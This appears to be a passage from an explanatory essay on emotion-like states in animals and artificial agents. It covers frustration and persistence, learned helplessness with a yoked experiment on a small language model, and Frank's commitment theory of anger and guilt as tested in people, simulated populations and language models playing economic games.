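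To explain this, Amsel proposed that a rat fed on only some runs comes to expect frustration as it runs. Because some of those runs still end in food, that expectation becomes a cue to keep running. Ivan Pavlov had found something similar in dogs that received food after a shock to the leg. The dogs eventually salivated at the shock instead of pulling the leg away.

Amsel's theory predicts that such persistence should carry over to other frustrating situations, and Green and colleagues cite evidence that it does. Rats that had received unreliable rewards later persisted longer even when the apparatus, the response and the need were different. An anti-anxiety drug removed the extra persistence in a runway, which also suggests that an emotion was involved.

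But an agent could persist for purely statistical reasons. If a lever has always produced a reward, one failure is a strong sign that something has changed. If it does so half the time, five presses in a row will all fail by chance about one time in 32, so it makes sense to keep trying. *Affective–associative two-process theory* also points out that Amsel's theory doesn't explain why partial rewards can make the same animal persist longer with one cue than with another, since general frustration tolerance should affect both. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of a frustration-like state unless it carries over to tasks where the agent has no statistical reason to persist.

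Some dopamine neurons may help produce persistence. Green and colleagues describe a type that fires more after a missing reward, in addition to the type that fires less. When researchers stimulated dopamine connections at the moments a reward was missing, rats kept seeking it even after it had stopped coming altogether. The standard prediction error would have weakened their reward-seeking.

### How fast should an agent work?

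Most reinforcement learning agents choose what to do but not how hard or fast to do it, so they have no way of showing a burst of effort. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, addressed this with a model in which an agent chooses both an action and how long to take over it. Acting fast costs more effort, but acting slowly delays all the rewards that come afterwards. The agent estimates the cost of delay from the average reward it has been getting per second. In a simple form, with t as the time taken,

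cost of acting = effort ÷ t + average reward × t

The best time t is √(effort ÷ average reward). If effort is 1 and the agent earns an average of 1 point per second, it should take one second. If the average falls to a quarter of a point per second, it should take two. For the same reason, a hungry animal might also work faster for water, since finishing sooner lets it get back to looking for food.

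Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine tracks this average. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* disputes this. In its experiments on people, changing dopamine altered how much effort a reward was worth to them but did not affect the cost of lost time. The calculation gives the best speed for an agent with these costs whether or not dopamine tracks the average.

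It also predicts that missing rewards should slow an agent down, because they lower the average. This fits the later stages of frustration but not the initial burst. A missed meal could speed the agent up by making the next one more valuable, but that explanation relies on hunger. The rats whose reward fell to one pellet held the lever longer than rats that had always received one pellet.

None of the standard agents described so far has a reason to try harder after a failure. An agent that always picks the highest-valued action repeats it unchanged until another action has a higher value, and one that chooses partly at random gradually shifts to the alternatives. An agent with a curiosity bonus for prediction error might return to the empty box because the missing food was surprising, but it would be seeking surprise rather than trying harder to get the food.

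Training could produce a burst of effort after a failure in an agent that remembers recent attempts and controls how hard it presses. An experimenter could train one group of agents with levers that sometimes stick and another with feeders that sometimes run out. Only the first group should learn to press harder after a failure, because pressing harder can free a stuck lever but can't refill a feeder. If those agents also pushed harder against an unfamiliar obstacle, and one internal state controlled the change, that state would be a good candidate for an analogue of frustration. A language model that retries a failed command and writes a complaint about it might only be imitating human writing.

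### A variable called stress

Engineers can also build in a reaction to repeated disappointment. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, gave an agent a variable called stress, which is a running average of its negative prediction errors:

new stress = 0.95 × old stress + 0.05 × size of the negative error

A positive error counts as zero. The formula resembles Eldar and Niv's model of mood, except that only bad surprises count and the result changes how fast the agent learns:

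learning rate = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as stress grows, so the learning rate can reach at most six times its normal level. Suppose an agent with no stress has three errors of −4 in a row. Stress rises to 0.2, then 0.39, then 0.57, and the learning rate reaches about 3.6 times normal. If nothing else goes wrong, stress then falls by 5% per step, halving in about 14 steps.

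Tiwari tested the agent on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. After 500 attempts, the program roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass. A standard agent never recovered, while the agent with the stress variable regained 90% of its earlier performance within 50 attempts. It also failed to recover when the effect of stress was switched off.

This shows that the variable did something useful, but the benefit may have come simply from a higher learning rate. The standard agent's learning rate had shrunk almost to zero by the time gravity changed, so that agent could barely learn. Stress settled at around 4 after the recovery instead of returning to zero. At 4, tanh is almost exactly 1, so the agent with the stress variable was in effect running at six times the normal learning rate throughout. Tiwari didn't compare it with an agent whose learning rate was fixed at that level.

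Tiwari also calls the variable frustration and describes its rise as a "panic signature", but the names add nothing to the evidence. If we rename it G0034, as in McDermott's exercise, we are left with a running average of disappointments that speeds up learning. Like an emotion, it persists and affects everything the agent is learning. But faster learning makes an agent abandon a failed action sooner. In the lever example, a learner that corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error needs 22 failures before pressing is no longer worth the effort. At six times that rate, it needs three. The variable therefore reproduces the later stages of frustration but not the burst.

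### The dogs that didn't jump

When effort keeps failing, an animal may stop trying, even in a new place where effort would work. Researchers in Richard Solomon's laboratory found this by accident in the 1960s. They had given dogs shocks after a tone while a harness kept them from escaping. When the researchers later put the dogs in a box where jumping over a low barrier would end a shock, most of the dogs failed to learn to jump.

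Two graduate students in the laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, suspected that the result depended on whether the dogs could control the shocks. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), they compared three groups of eight dogs. The first group received 64 shocks in the harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group was *yoked* to the first, meaning that their shocks lasted as long on average as the first group's, but pressing the panel did nothing. These dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

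A day later, all the dogs had ten trials in the box with the barrier. Dogs that had controlled their shocks failed to escape on 2.63 trials on average, and dogs that had not been shocked failed on 2.25. The yoked dogs failed on 7.25, and six of the eight failed on at least nine. Some of the yoked dogs occasionally jumped and ended the shock, but then endured it on the next trial. Five of the six worst-affected dogs still failed every trial a week later.

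Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. They defined control by comparing two probabilities:

control = chance that the shock ends if the dog acts − chance that it ends if the dog doesn't

A dog has control over a shock if the chance of the shock ending when it acts differs from the chance when it doesn't, since it can then help itself by acting or by holding back. For a yoked dog, the two chances are equal. Seligman and Maier thought that learning this made dogs less inclined to try in the new box and slower to notice when a jump had worked. They later named the theory *learned helplessness*.

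A value learner would also stop pressing a useless panel if pressing took any effort. But if it stored a separate estimate for each situation, it would start fresh in the new box and learn to jump as quickly as any other agent. Helplessness is more than ordinary learning because it carries over to a new task. The dogs also showed the reverse effect in a second experiment. Those that had first learned to escape by jumping pressed the panel more during inescapable shocks and could still escape afterwards.

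### Learning that one has control

Decades later, Seligman and Maier decided they had got the theory backwards. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock. Shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing neurons in the brainstem, which increases fear and inhibits escape. If an animal can control the shock, it learns this, and its prefrontal cortex then suppresses those neurons.

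The evidence came from rats that could end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Researchers temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex while the rats had control. The rats learned to turn the wheel as well as usual and ended their shocks as quickly, but they later had as much trouble escaping in a new box as yoked rats did. In the reverse experiment, researchers activated the same area in yoked rats, which then escaped well in the new box although they had never controlled their shocks.

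These results alone don't rule out the original theory, since a rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex might wrongly learn that it has no control. Silencing the area in yoked rats had no effect, which is stronger evidence against the theory. If helplessness came from detecting a lack of control, and this area detected it, silencing the area should have protected them. Another area could still have learned that control was lacking, but the revised theory doesn't require that assumption. The revised theory also explains why helplessness often fades within two or three days. The changes in the serotonin neurons last about that long, whereas a learned belief should last longer.

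Having control does not always protect an animal, even one with an intact brain. Baratta and colleagues found that female rats learned to use the wheel as well as males did, but having control did not protect them. Their brains relied more on the habit system than on the one that tracks which actions cause which outcomes. When researchers blocked one kind of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females switched to the second system and control did protect them. The perception of control seems to matter in people too. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links repeatedly feeling a lack of control to depression.

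An agent can have full control over its rewards and learn the right action without representing that it has control. This complicates the search for helplessness in artificial agents, because most of the agents discussed so far have control but don't represent it.

### Inactive agents in a harsh world

Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, simulated agents that repeatedly met threats, prey and possible allies. The agents learned how each action affected their physical condition and social standing. One type of agent gained standing through dominance, and a second type gained it by helping others. Hu trained separate agents with mild, moderate or severe threats, running 200 simulations for each combination of agent type and threat level.

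Under severe threats, the dominance agents did nothing 15.2% of the time on average, which Hu calls learned helplessness. They were never inactive under mild or moderate threats, and the helping agents were never inactive at all. In a further 1,000 simulations of dominance agents under severe threats, 704 were inactive about 20% of the time, while the other 296 hardly ever were. Hu attributes the split to chance differences in the agents' early experiences. The same kind of chance separated the foxes that gave up digging after a run of badgers from luckier foxes.

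But "learned helplessness" was an action Hu gave the agents, and the program selects it when every other action has too low a predicted value. Only how often the agents used it emerged from training, and an ordinary reward maximiser would also do nothing if every other action made things worse. Hu describes the inactivity as a rational response to overwhelming risk. That is a fair description of the result, but it fits the dogs poorly because they stayed passive when jumping would have helped them. The simulation had no yoked agents, so it can't separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of severe threats. Hu also didn't move agents from a harsh world to a mild one to see whether they stayed inactive.

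### Yoked copies of a language model

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the yoked design to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Schulz could start each pair from identical copies of the model, whereas animal experimenters have to compare two different individuals.

The copies played a game in which they gave two answers in a row, each either A or B. Copies with control received a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after anything else. Each was paired with a yoked copy, which received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 points whenever they started with B, to stand in for the effort of pressing a panel. Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The yoked copies did so in only 634 and mostly learned to avoid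 the penalty, similar to how the yoked dogs stopped pressing the panel.

Schulz then cleared everything except the copies' weights and trained them on a similar game with new symbols. Each copy had to learn each of the four possible answers in a separate run. The copies with control improved faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the early and later stages of training, their gain in expected reward was 0.0402 points larger than their twins'. Both groups performed about equally well after 16 rounds of training, so the advantage was in speed. A model about three times the size showed a similar advantage of 0.0390 points.

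This could mean that control had helped one copy or that the lack of it had harmed the other. To find out which, Schulz also trained reference copies that skipped the reward learning. The table compares their results with the dogs'.

| Earlier experience | Dogs: failures to escape in ten trials | Language models: gain relative to the reference copies |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.63 | +3.81 points |
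| No control | 7.25 | +0.56 points |
| No shocks or no reward learning | 2.25 | 0 |

The yoked dogs did much worse than the other dogs. Among the language models, the yoked copies did about as well as the reference copies, and the copies with control did better than both. So the models didn't show learned helplessness. The yoked copies also kept learning once their answers mattered, while some of the yoked dogs went back to enduring shocks after a successful jump.

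Schulz notes that the revised theory of helplessness also attributes the difference to what is learned from having control. But in rats, control works by suppressing a stress response, which the models don't have. If animals benefit from control in the way the models did, that benefit would be separate from protection against shock.

The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins. When Schulz trained other copies on those answers without the game's rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which is most of the benefit. A second experiment therefore fixed the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed answers picked at random. In every pair, the first copy was later faster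 to learn a new task with three options and three answers in a row. Its gain in the probability of a correct answer was 8.67 points larger.

Neither copy chose its answers in this experiment, so the result concerns whether rewards depend on answers, not whether the model exercises control. The advantage may have a simpler explanation. Rewards that always follow the same answer push the model's weights in a consistent direction, while random rewards push them in directions that partly cancel out. Schulz leaves open whether the consistent push is enough to explain the advantage, but the copies that gained 3.35 points from practice alone suggest that it might explain much of the advantage.

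The effect is at least hard to dismiss as imitation of human writing, because each pair received the same kind of prompts, none of which mentioned helplessness, and the difference was in how quickly further training changed the model. It could also matter in practice, because companies often train language models with rewards from another model that may score the same answer differently each time. Schulz suggests that such noise could slow a model's later learning as well as its current training, and proposes testing this by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run.

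## Anger, guilt and sympathy as commitments

Fear, curiosity and frustration can all help an agent working alone. Anger and guilt are harder to explain this way, because they often make people do things that leave them worse off. Someone might spend a day in court over a stolen bag, or return money that nobody would have missed. Several economists have argued that such feelings benefit the people who have them because others behave differently towards someone they know to be vengeful or honest.

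### A threat and a promise

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines a man whose $200 briefcase tempts a thief. If the thief takes it, the owner can press charges and get it back, but the day in court will cost him $300 in lost earnings. An owner who cares only about money will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this will steal the briefcase. But if the thief expects the owner to get angry enough to prosecute whatever it costs him, he leaves the briefcase alone and the owner never has to go to court.

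Promises raise the same difficulty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could expose. If the kidnapper knew that the victim could not bear to break his word, the victim would not need to confess anything.

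A commitment problem arises when people would gain by being bound to a threat or promise that will later be against their interest to keep. In 1987 the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that emotions can bind people in this way. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, made a similar argument about blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the theory by saying that guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats even when punishment wouldn't. Sympathy also helps people keep promises, since someone who cares about a partner is less tempted to cheat them.

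Suppose two business partners can each cooperate or cheat. They earn 4 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 6 and the other earns nothing. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each partner earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if neither cheats than if both do.

Cheating a cooperative partner brings 2 extra points, so guilt that feels worse than losing 2 points removes the temptation. Sympathy can be measured by w, the weight a person gives a partner's point relative to their own. Cooperating with a cooperative partner is then worth 4 + 4w and cheating is worth 6, so anyone with w above one half will cooperate. Prosecuting leaves the owner of the briefcase $100 poorer, so he'll do it if seeing the thief punished is worth more than $100 to him.

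People prone to these emotions lose money whenever they act on them. They gain because others avoid stealing from them and enter partnerships with them that would otherwise never have started, so the theory works only if others can tell in advance who has these emotions.

Commitment also has risks. A 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books discusses his example of nuclear deterrence. Once a country has been attacked, retaliation can no longer deter anyone, so the threat works only if the attacker expects the victim to take revenge anyway. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the teaching manual for Frank's economics textbook, adds that a leader known to want revenge may deter attacks but may also retaliate after an accident. The review also recalls three television technicians who died in 1982 trying to save a woman from a gunman. Their impulse to help did them no good because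 it didn't deter him.

### Why honest people don't take over

Frank's book uses the partners' payoffs in a model of a whole population. Cooperators have emotions that stop them from cheating, and defectors always cheat. The type that earns more becomes more common. Cooperators can give up 1 point to scrutinise the people they meet, which lets them identify one another with certainty and work only together, leaving defectors to deal with each other.

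Let h be the cooperators' share of the population. Then

cooperator who takes chances = 4 × h

cooperator who scrutinises = 4 − 1 = 3

defector when cooperators scrutinise = 2

defector when cooperators take chances = 6 × h + 2 × (1 − h) = 2 + 4 × h

Scrutiny is worthwhile when 3 > 4h, that is, when cooperators make up less than 75% of the population.

| Cooperators' share | What cooperators do | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Which type grows |
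|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Scrutinise | 3 | 2 | Cooperators |
| 70% | Scrutinise | 3 | 2 | Cooperators |
| 80% | Take chances | 3.2 | 5.2 | Defectors |
| 95% | Take chances | 3.8 | 5.8 | Defectors |

When defectors are common, cooperators check everyone, so defectors can pair only with one another and the cooperators' share of the population rises. Once it passes 75%, meeting a defector is too unlikely to make checking worthwhile. Cooperators stop checking, defectors can exploit them again, and the cooperators' share falls. The population therefore settles at about 75% cooperators.

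The share of cooperators stays near 75%, even though the two types never earn the same at any one moment. At 75%, cooperators earn 3 whether or not they check, while defectors earn 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they don't. The two types earn the same on average if cooperators check two-thirds of the time.

The result depends on how many points a cooperator gives up to scrutinise others. If scrutiny takes 0.4 points, the population balances at 90% cooperators. If it takes more than 2, cooperators who scrutinise earn less than defectors and die out. Cooperators also die out if scrutiny reveals nothing, because a cooperator who pairs without scrutiny always earns 2 points less than a defector. *Explaining Tastes* works through a version with payoffs of 6, 4, 8 and 0, in which the balance is at five-sixths cooperators. It also shows that cooperators would disappear if two paired defectors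 earned 5.5 points each, since a cooperator keeps only 5 after scrutiny.

A lasting mix of personalities can arise without anyone reading anyone else's emotions, so it isn't in itself evidence for Frank's theory. The same manual describes a population of friendly and aggressive individuals who can't recognise one another. Two friendly individuals get 3 each, two aggressive ones get nothing, and in a mixed pair the aggressive one gets 5 and the friendly one 1. This population settles at one-third friendly, because the average payoff from aggression falls as aggressive individuals meet each other more often.

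### Can people tell who will cheat?

In a 1993 experiment, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell if strangers will cooperate. They put 99 strangers into groups of three to talk for 30 minutes. The participants knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma for small sums with each of the others in their group, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. After talking, they predicted what their partners would do. About 74% of the choices were to cooperate. When participants predicted cooperation, they were right 81% of the time. When they predicted defection, they were right 57% of the time, although only about 26% of choices were to defect.

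This is clearly better than guessing, but it falls far short of the perfect scrutiny in Frank's model. If someone had dealt only with the people they expected to cooperate, their partners would have cooperated 81% of the time instead of 74%. With the model's payoffs, that improvement is worth 4 × 0.07 = 0.28 points, less than the 1 point the model deducts for scrutiny. People may read friends and colleagues much better than someone they met half an hour ago, but the experiment didn't test that.

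Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, including three of their own, in which participants also knew that a game was coming. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), so the odds of predicting cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for those who went on to defect. For example, if people expected 70% of the defectors to cooperate, they would have expected 84% of the cooperators to do so.

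The results varied a good deal. One of the new studies had an odds ratio of 0.90, no better than chance, and another had 4.00. Sparks and colleagues left out participants who openly said they would defect. Partners always believed these participants, so including them would have made people look more accurate, but it takes little skill to predict that someone will do what they have just announced.

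*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) found no such ability. In the study, 105 students talked in groups of three for ten minutes and only then learned about the game. They correctly guessed 109 of the 206 choices their partners made towards them, against about 108 expected by chance. They seem to have relied on their own intentions, because 87% of their guesses matched what they had just done to the same partner. People who watched the conversations on video, without knowing that a game would follow, guessed 228 of 409 choices correctly. Chance would have produced about 210, and the difference could easily be luck.

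The students in this experiment had no reason to lie, because they didn't know during the conversation that there would be anything to lie about. In the announced games, anyone planning to defect had to hide it for 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the study. Manson and colleagues object that this turns a test of detecting defectors into one of detecting liars. But detecting liars is close to what Frank's theory is about, since the blusher in his 1987 paper blushes when telling a lie. Together, the experiments suggest that people can sometimes detect a plan to cheat when the other person has to conceal it, but not that they can judge someone's general honesty from small talk.

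Even modest accuracy might not help people choose partners. Myagkov and Orbell's working paper *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports two sets of experiments in which students sat in view of one another and picked whom to play with, without having seen each other's earlier choices. Students who had never cooperated in the opening games were chosen by more than one person 18% of the time in one set and 22% in the other. For students who had cooperated most often, the figures were 12% and 3%. Few students cooperated often, so the figures for cooperators come from small groups. Still, the bias is the opposite of what Frank's theory predicts.

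A simpler explanation for why so many people cooperate in these games is that some of them may be protecting their reputations. Participants often attend the same university and have just met face to face. Sparks and colleagues suggest that, whatever the experimenter promises, people act as if their choice could affect how others treat them later. Cooperating for that reason doesn't require guilt or sympathy.

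### Faking the signs

Andy Gardner and Stuart West, who study the evolution of social behaviour, argue that Frank's model has a weakness biologists know as the green-beard problem. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness would receive help and give none, so its descendants would multiply until the helpers were gone. Frank's model leaves out the equivalent mutants, defectors who look like cooperators, so it does not explain what keeps them from taking over.

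Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake because the feeling itself produces the outward sign. A green beard does not cause helpfulness or result from it, so a mutation can easily remove the helpfulness and leave the beard. If guilt causes both the blush and the reluctance to cheat, a mutation that removes the guilt will remove the blush too. A mimic would need some other way to blush at the right moments.

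That makes mimics less likely but doesn't rule them out. Manson and colleagues point out that a mutation letting defectors produce the signal as easily as cooperators do would spread. They think an arms race between deceivers and sceptics could instead leave a population with a lot of cooperation and a little exploitation. Collins finds emotion suspiciously easy to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. The small-talk experiment fits this worry. Once Manson and colleagues controlled for participants' own choices, participants were more likely to expect cooperation from partners with more psychopathic traits.

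A stranger can't use blushing to tell an honest person with nothing to hide from a liar who feels no guilt, because neither of them blushes. This may be why Frank writes of being *known* to be a blusher, since the advantage goes to people whom others have already seen blush. But someone who has known you long enough to see you blush may also have seen whether you keep your promises, in which case your reputation could explain most of the advantage.

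People also respond to signs with no emotion behind them. David DeSteno and colleagues found that participants expected a humanoid robot to be less generous in a game when its operators made it cross its arms, lean back and touch its hands and face. The researchers had chosen these movements because people who made them more often in conversation had kept more for themselves. Manson and colleagues, however, found that students who often made the same movements were no more likely to defect. An engineer could therefore make a robot look trustworthy or untrustworthy without giving it the corresponding disposition.

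### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

The philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel, in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), reject Frank's game theory but try to save his main idea. They interpret him as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's proposal of *constrained maximization*. A constrained maximizer cooperates with other constrained maximizers, even when cheating would give a higher payoff. The economist Ken Binmore objected that this is incoherent. The payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything the player cares about, so if someone prefers to cooperate in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

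The partners' game illustrates Binmore's point. Suppose you feel 3 points' worth of guilt if you cheat someone who cooperated, but none if you both cheat. Cheating a cooperator is now worth 3 to you, while cooperating with them is worth 4. If your partner cheats, you still do better by cheating too, since you get 2 instead of 0. If both partners feel this way, they are in an *assurance game*, where each will cooperate if they are confident that the other will.

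Ross and Dumouchel argue that emotions help people become confident that others will cooperate. In their account, an emotion is a social signal whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, rather than an inner state that shows on the face. People use these signals to settle which game they are playing. Emotions can then serve as commitment devices in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas.

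Frank's theory can survive Binmore's objection if we keep two sets of payoffs separate. If payoffs are measured in offspring or resources, which matter for natural selection, the partners are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they also include feelings such as guilt, the partners are in an assurance game. Selection can favour guilt if it leads to better partnerships. The New York Review of Books made a related complaint when it accused Frank of sliding between saying that people don't pursue material benefit and saying that they obtain it indirectly. Both claims can be true, because people may have come to want other things through the material benefit that wanting them brought.

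Others still need to be able to detect the feeling even when the payoffs are separated. In 2001 the economists Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed mathematically that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, evolution generally favours plain self-interest. A hidden conscience lowers its owner's payoff without changing anyone else's behaviour.

On Ross and Dumouchel's account, anger is a public signal with a conventional meaning, so a program could take part in the convention by using the signal properly, whatever was going on inside it. But to have an analogue of anger in the sense used here, the program would need a state that made it follow through. If it threatened to break off negotiations but always accepted the next offer, people would soon stop taking its threats seriously.

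### Guilt that repairs a mistake

In some formal models, guilt has a function that doesn't depend on strangers reading faces. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, studied players who meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, sometimes defect by mistake, and can apologise afterwards. Guilt either makes an apology more trustworthy or reduces the payoff of the player who apologises. They found that guilt-prone players were more likely to evolve when relationships lasted a long time, apologising didn't reduce payoffs too much, and guilt was hard to fake.

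Frank's payoffs show why it can help if a player loses points by apologising. Suppose a player cheats and apologises in every round, and the partner always forgives. The cheat earns 6 points per round minus the points lost by apologising, while an honest player earns 4. If each apology loses the cheat more than 2 points, this strategy is worse than honesty. A player who cheats once loses those points only once. If the partner would otherwise never cooperate again, the player would lose 2 points in every later round, so an apology that loses 3 points leaves the player better off after two rounds.

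This weakens the objection about mimics, because a signal can be trustworthy even if it can be faked, as long as faking it would do the faker more harm than good. It also moves the explanation away from Frank's original problem, which was to explain honesty between people who may never meet again. Guilt is beneficial here because the same two people will meet again.

### Artificial agents that pay for guilt or envy

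Frank's model has four conditions. An emotion makes people give something up, others can detect that they are disposed to do so, those others change their behaviour as a result, and the disposition spreads because of what the people who have it gain. An artificial agent can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes simulations with 900 players and six strategies. In one strategy, a player that defected felt guilty, which meant that it gave up points until it cooperated again. It did so only if it learned that its partner also gave up points after defecting. Without that condition, defectors who felt no guilt could have taken advantage of it. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* calls this social guilt and compares it with a non-social kind, in which a player considers only its own state. Social guilt takes more effort because the player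 has to find out about others.

In these simulations, guilt affects the players' scores, and other players respond to it. But the researchers wrote the strategies, so the simulations show when guilt would spread, not whether it would appear. The researchers also told players about each other's guilt. Guilt can be hard to detect in the real world, as Science News notes, and the experiments on people found only a weak ability to detect it.

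Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues built something similar into agents that learn. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), groups of five agents played two games in which selfish learners do badly. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only if the players leave enough of them on the trees. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone gives up picking them to clean a river. Hughes and colleagues made the agents care about how their recent rewards compared with those of others. For two agents, the formula is

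felt reward = own reward − α × (how far behind) − β × (how far ahead)

An onlooker might call the α term envy or resentment and the β term guilt. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Suppose an agent with α at 5 and β at 0 has earned 10 points while a greedy neighbour has earned 20. Its felt reward is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. If it fines the neighbour, it has 9 points and the neighbour has −30, so its felt reward rises to 9. The agent punishes the neighbour, despite losing a point in the game's scoring, because it has learned from the felt reward.

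Agents that disliked being ahead did well in *Cleanup*, where they were more willing to clean the river. In *Harvest*, agents that disliked being behind helped to protect the orchard by fining those who picked too much. The others didn't need to recognise an envious agent in advance, because they learned from the fines. Fines make a threat credible more slowly than a visible temper does, and they work only on agents that survive the punishment and keep learning. The designers built in the envy, so the experiment shows that costly punishment is useful to a group, but not that training on ordinary rewards would produce it.

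### Does retaliation ever appear unprompted?

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate and to answer a defection with a defection, although nobody had built in a preference for retaliation.

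However, this kind of retaliation is an investment. A selfish agent has reason to retaliate because doing so makes the other agent more cooperative later. In a commitment problem, retaliation no longer benefits the agent by the time it has to carry it out. Researchers could look for commitment by telling agents that they are in the last round and checking whether they still give up reward to punish. An agent trained with that information should learn not to punish in the last round, but one trained without it may punish anyway because it can't tell the last round from the others. If its developers then switch off learning, it will go on punishing even where punishment is pointless, and anyone who knows this has a reason not to provoke it. An agent's limitations could therefore give it something like a credible temper, even if nobody intended it.

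The clearest case of costly retaliation emerging without a direct reward comes from simulated evolving populations. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. In *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund gave each simulated player two numbers, the share it would offer and the smallest share it would accept. Players that earned more had more offspring, whose numbers differed slightly from their parents'. Both numbers fell to low levels when proposers knew nothing about responders, but rose towards an even split when proposers could sometimes find out what a responder had accepted before.

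If another player is deciding how to split 10 points with you and nobody knows what you will accept, refusing an offer of 1 loses you a point and gains you nothing. If people know that you once took 1, they will keep offering you 1. A player known to refuse anything below 4 gets 4. Nowak and colleagues' players meet all of Frank's conditions, since refusing loses them points, others can learn about it and act on it, and the trait spreads for that reason. But they have no state that resembles anger, only a fixed number that determines which offers they refuse. The problem Frank described is enough to produce the commitment, but solving it doesn't require anything else that anger does, such as narrowing attention or fading with time.

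*Explaining Tastes* gives an example in which two people with 10 units of wealth each can earn another 10 together if they agree on how to divide it. If both cared only about their own wealth, either would accept a single unit. But in the example, each person's satisfaction is their own wealth squared, divided by the other's wealth, so they resent falling behind. Neither will accept less than about 3.03 units, and someone who knows this has to offer at least that much to reach a deal.

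### Language models at the bargaining table

Researchers have also had language models play such games. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai reported in 2023 that responders simulated by large models accepted fair offers much more often than very low ones, as people do, while the size of the offer made little difference with smaller models. In a 2024 study, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play several games, including the ultimatum game and the *trust game*. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Where ChatGPT differed from typical human players, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

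A receiver who returns money with nothing to gain behaves as a guilty or sympathetic person would. But ultimatum and trust games are among the best-known experiments in economics, so a model may only be reproducing accounts of human play from its training data. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

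Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Its behavior resembled a grudge but raised its own score, because defecting earns more than cooperating against a partner that always cooperates. To look for something like anger, an experimenter would have to test whether the model still punishes a partner when doing so lowers its own score. GPT-4 also became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, but this fits a grudge and a calculation of payoffs equally well.

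In 2024, Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues described an emotion to language models in the prompt before the models played games. GPT-4 mostly kept to the same strategy, but a description of anger could make its choices more like those of an angry person. Because the prompt supplied the emotion, we can learn little from this about whether a model would become angry after someone actually cheated it.

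Language models fit one of Frank's conditions unusually well, because opponents can find out in advance whether a model reliably refuses insulting offers. A company about to negotiate against a model can run a thousand copies of it to see how it reacts to a bad offer, which it can't do with a human business partner. It is less clear whether refusing leaves the model worse off, because in most of these studies the points exist only in the text and don't affect the model's training.

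| Agents | Do they give something up? | Can others detect the disposition? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players with guilt | Yes, points | Yes, the simulation informs them | Researchers wrote it and selection spread it |
| Learners that dislike inequality | Yes, when they pay to fine others | Only by getting fined | Designers put it into the reward |
| LOLA agents | Only in the short run | From repeated play | Learned, because it pays later |
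| Evolving ultimatum players | Yes, the offers they refuse | Sometimes, from earlier deals | Selection, because others responded |
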